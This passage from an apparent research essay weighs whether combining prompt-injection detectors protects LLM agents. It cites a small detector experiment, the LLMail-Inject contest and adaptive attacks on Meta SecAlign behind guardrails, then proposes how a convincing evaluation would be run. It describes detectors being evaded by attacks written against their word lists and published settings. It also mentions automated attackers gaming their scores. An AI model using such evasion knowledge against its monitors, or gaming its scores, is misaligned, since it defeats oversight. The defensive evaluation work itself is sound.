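Researchers disagree about how much it helps to run several detectors together. Munirathinam argues that an attacker who must evade several unrelated signals at once has a strictly harder job than one who must evade a stronger version of a single signal. If 1% of attempts evade one detector, 10% evade another, and the two are independent, only 0.1% evade both. The retry formula then gives a 39% chance of at least one success in 500 tries, down from 99.3% with the first detector alone.

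Munirathinam tested this on a small scale. A detector that compares text with known attack phrases caught 19 of 20 ordinary attacks, but none of 20 variants written with knowledge of its word list. A detector that flags changes in writing style caught 20 of 20 attacks, but none when the attacks exploited its published settings. The full set of 34 detectors still blocked all 20 attacks that evaded the style detector. Without its trained classifier, the set blocked 14 of them.

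The trained classifier flagged all 20 attacks on its own, so the other detectors added nothing in that run. Nobody had written the attacks to evade that classifier. The experiment shows that evading one detector doesn't automatically evade the rest, but it doesn't show how well the full set would work against an attacker who targets every detector in it. The suffix that evaded the Qwen probe but barely affected the text classifier is the same kind of evidence.

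The LLMail-Inject contest is a better test, because contestants were trying to beat the combined defences. On the data-theft task, 17% of teams beat the combination, while 32% beat the best single defence. If the four defences had stopped teams independently, only about 4% would have succeeded ($0.60 \times 0.53 \times 0.44 \times 0.32$). The gap makes sense if teams skilled enough to beat one defence are also more likely to beat the others. In the second phase, nobody beat the combined defences on GPT-4o-mini. The organisers had strengthened several defences at once by then, so they can't tell how much combining them contributed.

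Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks kept working even when they combined several guardrails, and conclude that adding more filters does not solve the underlying problem. Their detailed figures for combined defences cover Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, behind one filter at a time. Their search attack succeeded 96% of the time against the model alone, 82% to 95% of the time with three of the filters, and 64% of the time with PIGuard.

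In the same runs, the median number of tries before a success rose from 37 for the model alone to between 54 and 93 with a filter. That increase could matter to someone who can send only a few emails before a mail system blocks them, but it makes little difference to an automated attacker with 800 tries.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Combining detectors seems to make attacks harder, but there is little evidence that it stops an attacker who has many tries and good feedback. Detectors that make independent errors on ordinary traffic may still fail together under attack, because the attacker will search for the rare texts that all of them miss. If any one detector can block an email, adding detectors also increases false alarms.

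### A convincing test

A convincing test would attack the whole deployed system, including every detector and the agent behind them. The attackers would know the design, and the write-up would state exactly what else they could see. An attempt would count as a success only if it evaded detection and achieved the attacker's goal, because a harmless email that gets past a detector doesn't show that an attack would.

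The defender should set the threshold on separate clean traffic and keep it fixed during the attack. Otherwise the defender could stop more attacks by blocking more legitimate email. For the same reason, the results should include the false positive rate and the share of user tasks the agent still completes.

Evaluations should run fixed and adaptive attacks on the same cases, with an undefended agent for comparison. Plotting the attack success rate against the number of tries would let companies estimate their own risk, whether they allow 10 tries or can't limit them. A single success rate after 500 tries doesn't show how often attacks succeed within 10.

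Someone also has to check apparent successes by hand, because Nasr and colleagues found that their automated attackers sometimes learned to earn high scores without achieving the goal. They recommend using human testers alongside automated search, and suggest that designers try to break their own defence, since they are often best placed to find its weaknesses. An outside team should then try, with public code and enough computing power, because designers have less reason to keep going after their first attacks fail.
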